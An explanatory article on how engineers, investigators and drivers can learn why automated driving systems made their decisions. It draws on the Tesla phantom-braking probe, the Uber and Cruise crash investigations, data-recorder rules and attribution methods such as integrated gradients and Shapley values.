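# What Operators and Passengers Can Know About an AI System's Decisions, and What Interpretability Methods Add

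## What it means to know a machine's decision

Self-driving cars, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises, increasingly rely on neural networks to choose path and speed. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Interpretability methods are ways of finding out how a trained model arrives at its outputs. An explanation is a statement or display meant to tell a person why a system did what it did. Explanations can come from interpretability methods, but they don't have to, and a car can show its passengers a reason that played no part in the decision.

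Drivers most obviously want an explanation when a car brakes on an open road. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case in June 2026, describes the typical complaint as a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the agency identified no collisions. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Tesla's data also showed some behaviour that coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla issued two firmware updates in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

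The agency could therefore describe the conditions in which the cars braked and one change that came before the complaints, but it did not identify a cause in the software for any single braking event. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and said that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Who needs to know what

A car that brakes for no visible reason raises different questions for different people:

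- The supervising driver needs to know whether the system is failing now, and has a second or two to decide whether to take over. MIT News gave an example in September 2026: a car brakes inexplicably and blocks the path of an oncoming emergency vehicle.
- The passenger wants to know whether the ride is safe and what the car will do next.
- The engineer wants to know what to fix, which means finding what this event has in common with others.
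- The investigator wants to know what caused this event, and can spend months on the answer.

Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues at the French company Valeo and Sorbonne University make a similar division in their survey, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (2021). They expect users to want short, direct explanations, while courts, regulators and insurers need exhaustive, precise ones that experts will study at length. An investigator may want an account of one malfunction or of how the whole system works, including its source code and training data.

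The same survey lists "persuasive explanations" among the kinds suited to end users, because one purpose of explaining a car's behaviour to them is to build trust. That purpose can conflict with accuracy. Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may tune after-the-fact explanations to persuade, regardless of what happened inside the system. Such an explanation might calm a passenger, but it would not help an engineer understand how the system made its decision.

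The survey follows Doshi-Velez and Kortz, who say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. For phantom braking, the third question might be why the car braked under this bridge and not under the previous one.

### From sensor data to a trajectory

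A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Every unit in the network's first layer multiplies these numbers by its own stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative results into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

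where the w's are the weights, b is one more stored number and f is the simple function. The result, a, is an activation. The next layer takes the activations of the layer before as its inputs and repeats the operation with weights of its own. After many layers the final one puts out a trajectory, the planned path of the vehicle over the next few seconds with its speeds, for example as a list of positions half a second apart. Ordinary control software then turns the trajectory into steering and braking.

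Training sets the weights. In a common method called imitation, engineers collect recordings of human driving, feed the sensor data to the network and compare its trajectory with the human's path. A number called the loss measures the gap. The training software calculates which way to shift each weight to reduce the loss, shifts them all slightly, and moves on to the next examples.

Nobody enters a rule such as "slow down for shadows", but the network may come to behave as if it had one. Bridges cast shadows, so if the human drivers in the recordings often slowed near bridges, where traffic merges, weights that link shadows to lower speeds would reduce the loss. The manufacturer's engineers can read every weight, but they have no rule to look up, because the weights are unlabeled and each one contributes to many decisions.

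Good test results do not remove the difficulty. Zablocki and colleagues point out that the loss is only a proxy for driving well, and that a car's actions change its surroundings on the road but not in tests on recorded data. According to Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024), the practical problem for the person behind the wheel is that an opaque planner's failures are hard to anticipate. They add that most research on interpreting such systems has used simulations or toy setups.

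Developers sometimes describe what a driving network calculates as thinking, as the autonomous vehicle company Motional does on its website. The word can mean simply that the system represents information about its surroundings, compares options and selects one, without implying consciousness. This sense fits some planners better than others. Some generate a set of candidate trajectories, score each one and take the best, so an engineer can see which came second and by how much. Others output a single trajectory directly and may have no separate step for comparing options.

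### Three system designs

How much an outsider can learn about a system's decisions depends heavily on how the developers built it. A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where those objects will go, and planning picks a trajectory. Nearly all the early successes were modular, including Stanley, which in 2005 became the first autonomous vehicle to complete the desert race run by DARPA, the US military research agency, and Boss, which won DARPA's urban contest in 2007.

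People can inspect what each module passes to the next. If a car brakes on an open road and its object list contains a vehicle that was not there, the fault lies in perception. The list does not show why perception put a vehicle there, because the perception module is often itself a neural network. Zablocki and colleagues call the modular design "somewhat interpretable" but note that engineers choose the intermediate representations by hand, with no proof that these are the best ones for driving, and that an error in one module passes into the next.

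An end-to-end model is one trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. Pomerleau built the first vision-based one in 1988. This design removes the hand-made interfaces where an engineer could inspect the system. The network may still hold something equivalent to an object list, but someone would have to find it in a pattern across thousands of activations.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces actions, often with text about its reasons. That text is another output of the same network, and it may not match the trajectory unless the developers make the trajectory depend on it. It can still seem to restore the view of the system's decisions that the end-to-end design took away, because a driver can read "slowing for a merging truck" without any training.

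### Present, used, or the reason

Suppose a car with an end-to-end model is driving along a highway with nothing ahead in its lane and a truck in the next lane. It enters the shadow of a bridge and brakes, slowing by 15 mph. An engineer suspects that the shadow caused the braking. She might make three claims about the shadow's role, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim is that the system contains information about the shadow. To check this, she records the network's activations on thousands of images, some with shadows on the road and some without, and trains a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a given fact from a network's activations. If it can tell the two kinds of image apart in recordings it was not trained on, the information is there. This doesn't show that the information affected the trajectory. Plenty of what enters through a camera survives into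 later layers without affecting the trajectory, and a probe might recover the colour of the truck just as well.

She could make the stronger claim that the planner uses the information. That requires an intervention test, in which she changes one input, internal value or stated reason and sees whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts. She edits the shadows out of a large set of recorded scenes, leaves the rest of each image alone and runs the planner again. If the planned speeds rise, shadows affect what the planner does.

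The strongest claim is that the shadow was the reason for this particular braking. Suppose her edits show that shadows lower the planned speed by about 2 mph on average. When she edits the highway recording, the car still slows by 13 mph with the shadow removed, but by only 2 mph with the shadow left in and the truck removed. Most of the braking was due to the truck, which had drifted towards the lane marking. "The car braked because of the shadow" is therefore a poor answer to the investigator's question, even though information about the shadow was present and the planner used it.

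If the truck and the shadow were each enough to cause full braking, removing either one alone would change nothing, and a careless engineer would conclude that neither mattered. The engineer has to test removing them separately and together, which requires a recording of that exact moment that not every car keeps. A driver who reads "braking: shadow" on a screen will think the shadow caused the braking, even if the developer's only evidence is from a probe.

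### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. The distinction comes from research on language-processing systems, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many authors confused the two. In the highway example, "braking for the truck" would be faithful. "Braking for the shadow" would be largely unfaithful, but a driver who had just noticed the shadow might well find it plausible.

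An explanation can describe the road correctly and still misstate why the machine acted. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes this point about systems that answer questions about images, where a model may reach the correct conclusion by a different route from the sensible one in its explanation. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, and a car stops and displays "stopping for pedestrian", but its planner was responding to the painted stripes. The display gives a good reason to stop, but not the one the car acted on. The supervising driver would then expect the car to stop for a pedestrian where there are no stripes.

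Jacovi and Goldberg say that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking drivers whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility.

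An explanation can improve people's performance without showing how the model reached its answer, so measuring performance does not test whether the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although none of the highlighting had anything to do with how the model worked. A display in a car could similarly help a safety driver without helping an investigator find out how the system made a decision.

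An explanation therefore has to be checked against the model itself, with a test it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this requirement and cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods give the same output after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. The output of such a method cannot show what the model learned. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same scrutiny for models whose designers call them inherently interpretable, since that label is also a claim that needs testing.

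The available tests rest on assumptions of their own, and Jacovi and Goldberg set out three that researchers commonly make:

- Two models that make the same decisions reason in the same way. Driving offers an easy counterexample: on a test route where trucks always merge beneath a bridge, one planner could brake for the trucks and another for the shadow.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. If a display flips from "truck" to "shadow" between two nearly identical video frames while the braking stays the same, this assumption counts against the display. It is better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones, because confirmation would take a vast number of cases.
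- Each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Methods that colour in the important regions of an image often rely on this, and it is doubtful wherever two things matter only in combination, such as a pedestrian and a green light.

The problem remains open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, that researchers use different stand-ins for it, and that the resulting measures of faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will produce a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input. A developer might then be able to show that a car's explanations are reasonably faithful when it brakes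 behind other vehicles in daylight, without claiming the same for rain at night.

### The question in airliner cockpits

Airline pilots were asking about opaque automation well before cars had any. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, observed crews as automated flight control came into airline service. He found that they wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into that state and what it would do next. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), Wiener followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, but among those with more than a year's experience on it, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% said they did not understand some modes and features of the flight management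 system, the computer that stores the planned route and can fly the aircraft along it.

The percentages appear in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993). To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Thirty-eight reports concerned how the system calculates and flies a descent. In 25 of these, pilots indicated that they could not picture its planned path, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did. Another 28 described mode changes that nobody had commanded, such as a switch the system makes by itself when the airspeed leaves its target range. The counts show what kinds of trouble occurred but are weak evidence of how often, because few pilots replied and the survey asked specifically for surprises.

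In one incident, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where its descent should have begun, it stayed level, even though every relevant system was switched on. By the time the crew worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

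Engineers had written the rules that this computer followed and could have traced afterwards why the aircraft stayed level, but the crew could not do so in time. Sarter and Woods partly blamed opaque interfaces, which designers can improve. The computer stored the cruise altitude in a named field, and a better display could have drawn attention to it. A learned planner has no such field to display unless its developers build one in.

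## Intermediate outputs and crash logs

The most direct way to find out why a car braked is to look at the data its software stored at the time. In a modular system, the vehicle can save and time-stamp what each part passes to the next.

### What a modular system passes along

Perception software first produces detections, each with a position, a size, a class such as vehicle or pedestrian, and usually a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence of 0.9 should mean that nine in ten such detections are right, but this holds only if engineers have compared the network's confidence with its actual accuracy and adjusted the confidence to match. The software then links detections from successive moments into a track, the history of a single object. A single camera image or laser scan gives the object's position, but the software usually needs several in a row to work out its direction and speed.

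Prediction turns each track into one or more likely paths, often with a probability for each. Many planners then generate candidate trajectories and score them. Suppose a planner on a highway is comparing keeping the car's speed with braking. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 points multiplied by its probability, and braking adds 15 points for discomfort and delay. Perception has put a stopped vehicle on the object list with low confidence, so the planner uses a 4% chance of a collision if the car keeps its speed and 0.1% if it brakes. The total penalty is 40 points for keeping speed and 16 for braking, so the car brakes.

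An engineer with the log can see that braking won by 24 points and calculate that the car would have kept its speed if the 4% had been below 1.6%, with everything else unchanged. She can trace the 4% back to one detection and check the camera image to see whether a vehicle was there. The last log entry is the command to the brakes and steering, so she can tell whether the plan was bad or the control software carried out a good plan badly. If a component is a trained network, the log records only its output.

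### What end-to-end models remove and extra heads put back

An end-to-end model has no object list to save. The vehicle can store the sensor data and the trajectory, and also the activations in between if there is enough space.

Developers often make up for this with extra output heads. A head is a small set of final layers that turns the network's activations into one kind of output. One head produces the trajectory. Others might produce a list of objects, the lane lines, or an occupancy map, which divides the space around the car into cells and marks each as filled or empty. Engineers train all the heads together by adding up their losses:

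total loss = trajectory loss + a × occupancy loss + b × object loss + c × lane loss

where a, b and c set how much each extra task counts. The extra tasks help the network learn about its surroundings from fewer driving examples, and they give engineers something to look at.

Large developers describe such designs. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in October 2025 that Tesla uses a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, and that engineers can also have it output text and estimates of occupied space, objects and traffic signals. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that the parts of its system are trained together and exchange learned activations, but that the system also produces structured outputs, such as objects and road features, which help the company check its driving. Researchers at the British company Wayve similarly trained the image layers of an earlier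 driving network to produce images of depth, motion and surface type, then gave the driving layers the shared activations instead of those images.

In the Wayve arrangement, the object head can mislead because the planner never receives its list of objects. The head and the planner each compute their output from the same shared activations. In a modular system, the planner has to use the list to compute its trajectory.

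A network can show a pedestrian on the screen without using that information when it plans. Suppose h contains just two activations, and in all the training recordings both are 1 when a pedestrian is ahead and 0 when the road is clear. The object head learns to use the first activation and the planner learns to use the second, so the display always matches the braking in those recordings. Then, on a dark road with a pedestrian ahead, the first activation is 1 and the second is 0. The screen shows the pedestrian, but the car does not slow down because the planner uses only the second activation.

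A head is therefore much like a probe that developers trained along with the network. Its advantage over a probe added later is that training the heads together pushes the shared layers to represent objects clearly, which makes the planner more likely to rely on the same information. An intervention test can check whether it does in a particular case, but the engineer has to change the camera image or the activations. Deleting the pedestrian from the displayed list would prove nothing, because that could not change the trajectory.

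Developers can also make the extra outputs affect the decision. If a separate checker rejects any trajectory that runs through a filled cell of the occupancy map, the map influences what the car does, at least when the checker rejects one. A log of those rejections provides evidence about the decision that showing the map on a screen does not.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the recordings from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*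 (2019), includes a timeline of what the software computed.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left | None |
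| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Steering around no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
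| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The predicted paths resulted from how Uber had designed the software. It assigned vehicles and bicycles typical goals, so it expected one in a traffic lane to continue along it. An object of class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, even though the change in the pedestrian's position was the best evidence that she was crossing the road. The software had been detecting her for more than four seconds before it placed her fully in the car's path.

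The delay before braking was also deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver at the start of that second, during which the car covered about 60 feet. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause.

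If the car still could not avoid a crash within the braking limits after the delay, the design called for an alert and a gradual slowdown rather than full braking to make the impact less severe. Even without the delay, the late prediction left little chance to stop. Only 1.2 seconds remained when the software detected the emergency, and at the permitted rate the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum.

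The log also shows why the car had begun to slow by 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software placed an object partly in the car's lane. The car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Anyone who had only the speed record might have concluded that the car was reacting to the pedestrian.

The Uber crash log shows that the sensors detected the pedestrian, how the software classified her, where it expected her to go and why the brakes stayed off. Investigators could not have learned all of this from the log alone. It contains the words "static" and "tracking history unavailable", but they needed Uber's account of the design to learn why one followed from the other. The NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but the timeline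 does not explain why the label switched back and forth between vehicle, other and bicycle.

The software's decisions were only part of the cause of the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers. An inward-facing camera showed that the driver had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

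Suppose the same car had used an end-to-end model without extra heads, and had planned the same path at the same speed. The investigators would have had the sensor recordings and a series of planned trajectories that ran through the place where the pedestrian was about to be. Several faults would fit that evidence, and each would need a different repair. The network might not have detected her at all. It might have detected her but predicted, in effect, that she would stay in the left lane. Or it might have represented her path correctly but given it too little weight.

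An object head might have shown the same flickering labels, which would have helped. But with no written rule linking a change of label to a lost history, the investigators would have had to test on the network itself whether the flicker caused the failure to brake. An end-to-end model might also never have had this fault, which came from a rule that people wrote. Uber was able to find that rule and removed it after the crash.

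### What the Cruise car took the impact to be

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation of the company's conduct, along with a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. For the review, Exponent examined the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame and interviewed Cruise's engineers.

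The car tracked the pedestrian correctly from 38 seconds before it hit her until shortly after the Nissan struck her. It checked whether her path or the Nissan's would cross its own, but not whether the two would collide with each other. Once the Nissan had struck her, the car classified and tracked her only intermittently. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact because it detected an unidentified object ahead, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

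The car's response depended on where its software located the impact. The collision detection worked out that position from the object tracks it had just before contact. By then the front of the car hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, and only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so its response was to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal collision with a person.

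The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its onboard map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the planner did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph.

The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. One of the side cameras had the legs of the woman underneath in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. A passenger who felt the car stop might plausibly but wrongly have supposed that the software had finally recognized her.

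Exponent called the software's incorrect finding of a side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. The software also no longer classified the object as a pedestrian, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the pull-over because, after a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. Exponent could establish this by reading the collision rules, but would have needed a test if the response had been learned.

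Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, read the same evidence more critically. He pointed out that the car's speed had more than doubled during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing its lane, before the Nissan reached her. Cruise's prediction model, a trained network, had predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. The log contains that prediction but not what it was based on. Koopman also argued that a car that had just lost track of a pedestrian in a collision should not have moved again without permission from remote staff. The Cruise car moved about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff had connected.

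The two accounts also differ in emphasis on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a braking command would have been just early enough if given 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane. Koopman stressed that stopping was physically possible, while Exponent stressed that the collision may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Investigators can use the log to work out when the car could last have stopped, but not to decide how quickly a robotaxi ought to react.

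### Who holds the record

Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the data was accurate or complete. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) described the published analysis as heavily redacted. Much of the part on how the software interpreted the collision is blacked out, so outsiders can read Exponent's conclusions but cannot check most of the steps that led to them.

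Regulators had depended on Cruise for information about the crash from the first day. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The full 45-second video from nine cameras became available at 2:14 the next morning, but staff weren't notified until 6:28. According to the law firm's investigation, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with government officials. The employees who attended planned to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The law firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

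The relatives of a crash victim have less power than a regulator to demand data. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver assistance went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while the driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). He and Benavides's family sued Tesla and asked for the car's data on the crash.

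Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla denied having the data. The plaintiffs had the contents of a chip from the car and hired a hacker known as greentheonly to decode them. According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), he found the key data, marked for deletion, within minutes of plugging in a copy. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the car's record of the collision moments after it happened. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers. This alone does not show whether the company hid the data or failed to look properly. The plaintiffs got the data only because the chip had survived and somebody outside Tesla could read it.

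In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, puts the award at more than $240 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Tesla was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. The plaintiffs maintain that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash.

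### What the law requires vehicles to keep

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, a small memory that saves a few seconds of data when the car detects a crash. The EU requires one in new cars. US law does not, but it sets the minimum data that a recorder must save if a manufacturer installs one. The long-standing US minimum includes speed, accelerator position and brake use for the five seconds before the crash, sampled twice a second, along with seat belt use and airbag timing. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens the period before the crash to 20 seconds and raises the rate to ten samples a second.

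These recorders were designed when a person made every driving decision, so they can show that a car braked but hold no object list or planned path. In Tempe, the Volvo's own modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. The module meant to record the Volvo's driver-assistance functions held no data about them because Uber's system had switched them off. Everything in the timeline above came from equipment that Uber had installed for its own development work.

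United Nations Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, requires a data storage system for automated driving. This records when the driving system was switched on or off and how, when it prompted the driver to take over, when it began and ended an emergency manoeuvre, and when it detected a collision or a serious failure. A court can use these entries to establish whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment, but they do not explain why the system drove as it did.

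California's rules come closer to meeting the needs of someone investigating a software decision. Manufacturers that deploy autonomous vehicles there must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. This data shows what was there for the software to detect. To find out how the software interpreted that data, the investigator also needs the exact version of the software, which stays with the manufacturer. None of these three sets of rules requires a vehicle to save its object tracks, rejected trajectories or activations.

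### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

Engineers who have the sensor data and the software can replay a crash. In the simplest replay, they feed the recording into the software and look at what it computes. They can also run an intervention test, in which they change one thing, such as a rule, a map label or an object in the scene, and check whether the decision changes.

The recording is no longer enough once the car behaves differently. If the altered software brakes two seconds earlier, the cameras are in different positions from then on, and the recording doesn't show what they would have seen. A simulator has to supply the missing sensor data, and somebody has to decide what the other people in the scene would have done.

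NTSB reports two such simulations of the Tempe crash. Volvo tested what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it on. In 20 simulated runs with different walking speeds and angles for the pedestrian, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she kept walking in a straight line at a steady speed. The second assumption matters because in the 17 successful runs the car slowed just enough for her to get out of the way, and a real person who saw the car might have stopped in front of it.

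Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which was six months newer. The new version classed her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the impact, so there was no collision. This suggests that the new software would have avoided the crash, but it doesn't show which fault in the old software was decisive, because Uber had made several changes since then. These included keeping an object's history when its class changed, allowing for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks and removing the one-second delay. To separate their effects, Uber would have had to start with the old software and test the changes one at a time, then in combination. Both simulations also came from companies with an interest in the outcome.

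Engineers have a harder time changing a single step of the reasoning in an end-to-end model. They can change the scene or the activations, but there is no rule about tracking history to switch off. Many driving networks also combine several seconds of input, so engineers need the information the network carried over from earlier images. If a replay starts too late, the network may make a different decision from the same final images.

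Simulated images must also be realistic enough that the network responds as it would to the real scene, because an end-to-end model takes in pixels, not a list of objects. Some developers now use trained networks to generate the video. Wayve presented one called GAIA-3 in December 2025 as a way to re-create recorded drives with controlled changes, such as a different path for the car. Small errors in the generated images could make the car brake when it would not have in the real scene, or keep it from braking when it would have. An engineer who wants to know whether a shadow made the car brake should therefore first run the re-created scene with the shadow left in, because she can learn nothing from removing it unless the car brakes in that run too.

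## Attribution: which inputs moved the decision

Before replaying a braking event with one thing removed, an engineer has to decide what to remove. The shadow is a candidate, but the image also contains a truck, lane markings, a road sign and much else. Attribution methods narrow the search by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes attribution as the most prevalent kind of explanation method and distinguishes between scoring pixels and scoring whole objects. Software can display pixel scores as a coloured heat map over the camera image.

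### Heat maps from gradients

The gradient for a pixel is how much the output changes per unit of change in that pixel, for a tiny change. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the planned braking by 0.02, the gradient is 2. Software can compute the gradients for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

A pixel can cause a car to brake and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose a planner brakes in response to the tail lights of the car ahead, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Braking rises by 10 points per unit of brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, then stays at 5 points. At a brightness of 0.9, making the lights slightly brighter or dimmer does not change the braking, so the gradient is zero, even though the planner would not brake at all without the lights.

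A method called integrated gradients solves this problem. It fades gradually from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real image, x′ is the baseline, F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the tail-light example, the gradient is 10 for the first five-ninths of the fade and zero after that, so the average is about 5.56. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 5, which is all of the braking. The pixel scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the baseline, a property researchers call completeness.

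The choice of baseline affects the scores. If the baseline is black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel in the real image, so that pixel scores zero however the network uses it. A dark shadow on the road would therefore tend to score low even if it made the car brake.

### Heat maps from covering things up

Occlusion works without access to the network's internals. The engineer covers one square of the image with grey, runs the planner again and records how much the braking changes. She repeats this for every square, which takes 300 runs for a 20-by-15 grid, and colours each square by the size of the change.

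Each run is a small intervention test, but it tests the effect of putting a grey square there. The training images probably contained no grey squares, so the car might brake in response to the square itself. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compared ways to hide whole objects and found that the shape of the cover matters too. A cover that follows the object's outline leaves a silhouette that a model may still recognize. A rectangle hides the outline but can also hide parts of neighbouring objects. Covering the rectangle and then uncovering the neighbours worked best overall.

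### Sharing out the braking between two objects

Covering one object at a time gives misleading results when objects matter in combination. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, address this by adding the objects to an empty scene in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when it arrives. The formula for object i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

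where n is the number of objects and the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The output when only the objects in S are visible is v(S), so the second bracket is what object i adds to the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group arrives before i.

Suppose a car approaches a traffic cone and a parked car, and an engineer measures how hard its planner brakes in four versions of the scene:

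| Objects visible | Braking score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Cone only | 1 |
| Parked car only | 3 |
| Both | 8 |

If the cone is added first, it raises the braking score by 1, and the parked car then raises it by 7. If the parked car is added first, it raises the score by 3, and the cone then raises it by 5. The cone's Shapley value is the average of 1 and 5, which is 3, and the parked car's is the average of 7 and 3, which is 5. The two values add up to the full braking score of 8.

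Removing the cone from the full scene lowers the braking by 5, and showing the cone alone produces braking of 1, so neither result equals the cone's Shapley value of 3. Shapley values are more helpful than single removals when two objects, such as the truck and the shadow, are each enough to cause full braking. If the full score is 8, each object gets 4.

The number of versions doubles with each added object, so a scene with 15 objects has 32,768. In practice, software runs a sample of them and estimates the values.

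### Early heat maps for steering

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presents heat maps for PilotNet, a network Nvidia built to turn camera images into steering commands. The method averages the activations in each image-processing layer. It enlarges the average from the top layer to the size of the layer below, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats this down to the original image. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and the grass beside the road.

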